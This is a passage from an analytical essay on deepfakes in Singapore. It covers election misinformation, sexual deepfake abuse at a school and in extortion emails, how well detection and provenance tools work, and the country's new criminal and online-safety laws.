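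The home affairs ministry announced the one listed takedown on 25 April (MHA, 2025). Officials had ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts because foreigners may not publish election advertising. This rule is stricter than the definition in Haciyakupoglu's 2020 reports, since a foreigner can break it by posting openly. CSA's *Advisory to Election Candidates About Foreign Interference and Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) was closer to her group's wording, describing interference as manipulation by "covert and deceptive means". One Malaysian politician accused of meddling through his Facebook posts denied trying to influence the vote.

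There was also covert activity on a larger scale. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reported that a network of over 900 fake Facebook accounts had posted more than 5,000 comments by 29 April. Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025) reported that a separate group of more than 20 fake accounts attacked candidates, and that many of them used AI-generated pictures to pass as Singaporeans. The ban doesn't cover fake voters, even if their pictures look real.

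In July 2025 Teo said that the country had not experienced a surge in malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. As the minister behind the law, she had an interest in declaring the election clean, but survey evidence is consistent with her account. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) found that most respondents rarely or never came across AI-manipulated content. Even so, about two-thirds said they distrusted online information because deepfakes exist. Distrust was therefore more common than regular encounters with fakes that people recognised.

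### Did deepfakes change votes or add volume?

The Slovak case worried both Teo and He most. Two days before the country's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost. Teo told Parliament that nobody could say with certainty whether the recording contributed to the defeat, and that political scientists had on the whole concluded that it was not enough on its own to explain the result. A smaller effect is still possible, but it would be very hard to detect in a single election where many other things were happening.

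The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the amount of synthetic content. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) examined videos from AI-made news channels after Canada's 2025 election. Twenty-three cast doubt on the electoral process, mainly in two districts. Some alleged an unexplained surge in advance votes for the Liberal Party in one district, although Elections Canada doesn't publish advance votes by party. DFRLab thought the software might have invented some of these claims by itself. The videos discussed a recount, so they came too late to change anyone's vote, but they could still make viewers doubt the result.

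Singapore faced something similar in early 2026, long after the ban had ended with the election. CNA analysed nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos in Chinese, from more than 30 channels, and found that seven in ten attacked Wong, according to Malay Mail (2026). The videos had drawn millions of views. Some claimed that he had "fallen from power", and others that his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to dismiss him, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). YouTube closed the channels CNA had flagged.

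The government could have used POFMA but chose not to. In MDDI (2026), a parliamentary answer from May, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked whether officials tested such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they were too obviously fabricated to need an order. Officials' own judgement is an imperfect guide, because a video they find absurd may still persuade someone else. Teo had made much the same point in 2024, when she told MPs that residents had fallen for scam videos of the prime minister giving investment advice.

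People may keep watching a video even after they recognise it as fake. CNA also found more than 300 AI-generated videos that used the likeness of Jack Ma, the Chinese billionaire, to spread falsehoods about Singapore. Together they had over a million views. In NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, explained why viewers keep watching material they half-suspect is synthetic. "Detection does not equal rejection", he said. View counts don't measure how many viewers believed the videos, or whether any of them could vote in Singapore.

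## Deepfake abuse and the measures she recommends

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake. Haciyakupoglu and Rao open their December 2024 op-ed in The Diplomat with two Singapore cases involving such images.

### The school and the extortion emails

In early November 2024, students at the Singapore Sports School made and circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The school disciplined several of those responsible, with punishments that included caning, suspension from school, training and boarding, and a ban on sports trips. Parents went to the police, and some wanted the school to expel the offenders because the girls no longer felt safe.

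News then broke that more than 100 public servants, including five ministers, had received extortion emails with "compromising" deepfake images. Haciyakupoglu and Rao call this "sextortion", meaning blackmail with sexually compromising material. The blackmailer doesn't need to convince the public that the image is real, as long as the target fears what will happen if it gets out.

They conclude that anyone can be a target, public figure or not. That seems right, but some victims were much better able to defend themselves than others. A schoolgirl whose classmates are passing around a fake picture of her can't deny it on national television, as a minister can.

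### Consent and gender

Haciyakupoglu and Rao treat the school images as image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without their consent. This puts a deepfake nude in the same category as a hidden-camera video or a leaked private photograph. On this view, the main wrong is the lack of consent, and it matters less that the image is fake. A girl who posts a photo of herself at training has agreed to let people see it, but not to let a classmate turn it into a fake nude.

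This kind of abuse predates deepfakes. They mention earlier Singapore cases in which offenders put women's faces on topless bodies, and a recent one in which a man secretly filmed his wife's niece and edited her face onto pornographic videos.

Their second argument is about gender. They cite studies suggesting that most survivors of image-based sexual abuse are women and that men are more likely to commit it. They also cite a study by SG Her Empowerment (SHE), a Singapore charity, in which more than half of the young participants named the sexualisation or objectification of women as a negative effect of generative AI. The SHE finding is about opinions, and the other studies cover image-based abuse in general, so none of them shows what share of deepfake victims are women. The extortion case adds little evidence on this point, because they don't say how many of the targeted officials were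 women.

Haciyakupoglu had been writing about gendered abuse for three years by then, mostly with Yasmine Wong. In the summary of their 2021 policy report for RSIS, they wrote that online harassment and gendered disinformation can "hamper democratic participation by women and marginalised groups", and that foreign actors or domestic politicians may exploit the divisions such abuse deepens. In a 2022 op-ed for The Diplomat, they warned that digital abuse has real-world consequences for victims. They also edited the book *Gender and Security in Digital Space*, for which Haciyakupoglu wrote a chapter on online harassment and women's political speech in Malaysia. She also contributed to the study behind UN Women's *Women, Peace and Digital (In)Security in South-East Asia* (2024), which looked at women's experiences of gender-based violence involving technology.

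This earlier work suggests that deepfakes could affect an election without deceiving any voters, because a woman who expects people to make sexual fakes of her may decide not to stand for office or speak up. Haciyakupoglu and Rao don't make this connection in their 2024 work, and testing it would require evidence about women who stayed out of politics for that reason.

### What they recommend, and to whom

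Haciyakupoglu and Rao want a "whole-of-society approach" that combines cybersecurity, regulation and public awareness. The table sorts the advice in their op-ed by who would have to act on it.

| Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| AI developers and app makers | Take part in a wider discussion of their responsibilities, along with open-source developers and start-ups |
| Government | Make sure companies follow best practice where no enforceable rule exists, and keep the means to step in |
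| Police | Train officers to handle these cases properly and with sensitivity |
| Schools | Teach consent, sexuality and good conduct online, and guide boys away from the "manosphere", online spaces that spread toxic ideas of masculinity |
| Targeted officials | Report extortion emails, and don't contact or pay the sender |
| Internet users | Use good passwords, share images carefully, don't pass on unverified information, and learn what to do if targeted |

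They also want survivors to have easy access to support and redress, and experts to keep checking whether safeguards work.

The advice to officials is the most practical, since refusing to pay denies the blackmailer a reward. The advice to internet users, such as using strong passwords, would have done little for the girls at the Sports School. A classmate with an ordinary photograph doesn't need to break into an account, and few teenagers could keep every picture of themselves away from their classmates. Haciyakupoglu and Rao say that awareness protects people only "to some extent" and that individuals shouldn't have to carry the burden alone.

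Lessons on consent seem better suited to the school case because they address the students who might make the images. But Haciyakupoglu and Rao offer no evidence on how well such lessons work.

Their recommendation to developers is the vaguest. They point out that smaller companies may lack the means or motivation to build in safeguards, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary action. But they don't say what developers should be required to do, or what should happen to a developer whose app makes fake nude images of schoolgirls.

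### What AI changed in her advice

Much of this was already in *Countering Fake News*, the 2018 survey that she wrote with three colleagues at RSIS. They thought it was too early to judge the new laws, and they recommended adding three sets of measures:

- Before trouble starts, governments should prepare for specific events such as elections, together with industry, civil society and regional bodies.
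- When a falsehood spreads, they need a crisis communications plan and fact-checkers.
- Over the long term, they should teach media literacy, encourage responsible sharing and define what technology companies are responsible for.

Both texts reflect the belief that law needs help from education and industry, as does the support for media literacy in her Gaza commentary. This view is common. *A Review of Anti-Misinformation/Disinformation Measures and Actions Taken by Governments* (2025), a later RSIS paper, grouped the measures it covered mainly into regulation, task forces and public education.

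The 2024 op-ed differs from the 2018 summary in two main ways. The summary names Facebook, Twitter and Google, which carry false content, while Haciyakupoglu and Rao also hold the makers of the tools responsible. The op-ed also discusses trauma, police sensitivity and redress for individual victims, which the summary had no need to cover because it focused on damage to national security.

Haciyakupoglu's 2019 op-ed, *Southeast Asia's Battle Against Disinformation*, asked why members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) found it hard to cooperate, a problem her 2024 op-ed barely touches. Some members had much more money and expertise than others, and she worried that the weaker ones could become testing grounds for disinformation campaigns funded by outsiders. European states could organise against Russia, but ASEAN had no agreed adversary, and critics accused some of its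 governments of spreading disinformation themselves. She recommended starting with small projects on specific issues, sharing resources, and working out where members' aims overlapped or clashed.

Those obstacles matter for deepfake abuse too, because the person who makes an image may live in a different country from the person it shows. Haciyakupoglu and Rao mention borders as a barrier to investigation and redress but propose no regional measures.

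### How detection works and where it fails

Detection means examining a file for signs that someone generated or altered it. A developer typically trains a detector on many real and fake examples, and it learns patterns that tend to separate them, such as odd textures, mismatched edges where a face meets a body, or unnatural movement between frames. The detector gives each new file a score, and the user decides how high a score counts as fake. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

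Haciyakupoglu and Rao predicted that AI-based detection would become more sophisticated "with time and greater adoption" and would have a greater impact on harmful deepfakes. They gave no date or measure of success.

Researchers often grade detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Old tests overstate how well detectors work. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a detector that scored around 99% on two standard academic collections and around 80% on fakes collected from the internet.

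*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured the gap using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had shared on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

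The main weakness of detectors is that they learn to recognize traces left by the generators in their training set, and a new generator leaves different traces. Sharing a file also damages the evidence, since platforms compress uploads, and a screenshot or screen recording can hide the original traces. Some high scores may not reflect an ability to detect manipulation, because a detector can learn an irrelevant difference between the real and fake clips in a collection. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts like this.

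Detectors have also done poorly in newer tests. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven conventional detectors on video from nine recent sources. The detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests, but on the new video their average AUC was between 50.9% and 57.3% for open-source generators and between 43.9% and 54.0% for closed ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine videos, they caught on average only 2.8% to 6.4% of the fakes from closed generators, about as many as flagging 5% of all videos at random would catch.

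These were conventional research detectors, so a large platform with a commercial tool may do better. Detection of still images also shows signs of progress. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that CoDA, a 2026 detector, averaged between 95.9% and 98.2% accuracy on three sets of test images. In another comparison in the review, however, its accuracy was 91.0% on one test and 77.7% on another. *DF26* (2026) provides a new benchmark for fake speeches, the most relevant kind of deepfake in elections, with videos from generators such as Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. Its researchers built it because detectors that do well on older collections often fail on generators they weren't trained on.

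The first half of the 2024 forecast looks right, since detectors have become more sophisticated. The second half has much less support, because the fakes have improved too. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* proposes updating detectors continuously, but someone has to collect examples from each new generator first. In the meantime, a false alarm can give a politician a technical-looking reason to dismiss a genuine recording.

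Even a perfect detector would have limited value in a case like the one at the Sports School. It could show that a nude image was synthetic, which might help a girl's reputation, but the image would still be humiliating. It also could not detect whether the person in the picture had agreed to it.

### Provenance

Provenance is a record attached to a file, or a mark embedded in it, that shows where the file came from and how it changed. Haciyakupoglu and Rao cite Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI as an example of new policy. They don't discuss provenance, but it is one of the nine areas the framework covers, and the framework describes two techniques for it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation published the framework in May 2024 as voluntary guidance.

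The first is digital watermarking. As a generator produces an image or a sound, it makes tiny changes that people don't notice but that software can detect if it knows the pattern. The second is cryptographic provenance. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file and signs the record with a secret key. The signature is tied to the exact contents of the file, so if someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches and a viewer's software can warn of the change.

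Both techniques avoid the guesswork of detection, but they depend on the toolmaker's cooperation. A student who wants to make fake nudes can choose an app that adds no watermark. A screenshot usually lacks the signed record, and heavy editing can weaken a watermark. Most genuine files have no record either, so a missing record doesn't show whether a file is fake.

A video can have a valid provenance record and still be used to support a false claim. The Guatemalan video that people passed off as footage from Gaza was genuine, and a record could have exposed the false caption only if it included the date or place and viewers had checked it. Provenance is therefore most useful to people who want others to believe them, such as a news agency or a prime minister trying to prove that he is alive. It offers much less protection to the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the abuser has no reason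 to use it.

### The criminal law since 2025

The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't impose the enforceable duties that Haciyakupoglu and Rao wanted. In November 2025, Singapore's Parliament passed two laws that go further, one on crimes and the other on relief for victims.

The criminal law already covered much of what happened at the Sports School. Haciyakupoglu and Rao noted that doctored photographs could be an offence under the Penal Code. In *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, Sim (2025), a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the existing offences applied when someone altered an image to depict the victim. It was a crime to possess, access, distribute or threaten to distribute such an image without consent. But the definition did not cover images that AI had generated from scratch.

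The amendments closed that gap on 17 August 2026, according to the home affairs ministry's statement *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2026). They also made it an offence to produce an intimate image without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Prison is mandatory if the image shows a child under 14. In *First Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2025), the ministry said that the production offence filled no gap "in practice", since anyone who makes such an image also possesses it. The new offence makes the law clearer but probably won't catch many people the earlier law would have missed.

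Other changes apply more to blackmail and large chat groups. Sim said that prosecutors don't need to prove that an intimate image exists to convict someone of threatening to distribute it, so a blackmailer who is bluffing can still be guilty. Anyone who sends obscene material electronically to ten or more people now faces up to two years in prison, and someone who runs an online group for that purpose faces up to five. Sim cited "SG Nasi Lemak", a chat group in which more than 44,000 members shared obscene material involving women and girls.

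### The Online Safety Commission

A criminal conviction can come long after an image has spread. Haciyakupoglu and Rao worried about victims who don't know who abused them, and about abuse that is discovered late, happens in large online communities or crosses borders. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 addresses several of these problems. It created the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026.

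The Commission's first phase covers five kinds of harm, including intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. According to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), victims of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and give it 24 hours to respond, but victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to the Commission. Reporting is free, and a parent can report on behalf of a child.

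If the Commissioner has reason to suspect harm, the office can order the person who posted the image, the group's administrator or the platform to block access to it. Ignoring an order is a crime. Platforms previously took four days or more to respond to victims, according to the Straits Times report *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026). The Commission's powers should shorten that wait, but by how much depends on how quickly it assesses reports and how readily platforms comply.

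The Act also gives victims new grounds to sue. If the claim succeeds, a court must award at least S$5,000 for each intimate image, and the victim doesn't have to prove a financial loss. A victim who doesn't know who the abuser is can ask the Commission for identifying information to sue. The Commissioner can require platforms to provide a name or contact details, according to *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026), an earlier release from the Ministry of Law. This will help only if the platform has accurate details, and collecting damages from someone overseas may still be difficult.

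These measures match much of the redress Haciyakupoglu and Rao asked for. SHE, whose research they cited, is one of the charities that help victims report abuse and find counselling. The overlap doesn't mean that the op-ed influenced the government. Lee and Koh date the proposal for the agency to 2024, and Haciyakupoglu and Rao don't mention it.

The government did less about the companies that make the tools. The new civil duties apply to people who post harmful material, administrators of online spaces, and platforms. According to the home affairs ministry, the criminal amendments punish people who produce or circulate the images or run groups for sharing them. Neither set of changes appears to give the developer of a "nudify" app a specific duty to stop users from making fake nude images of their classmates.
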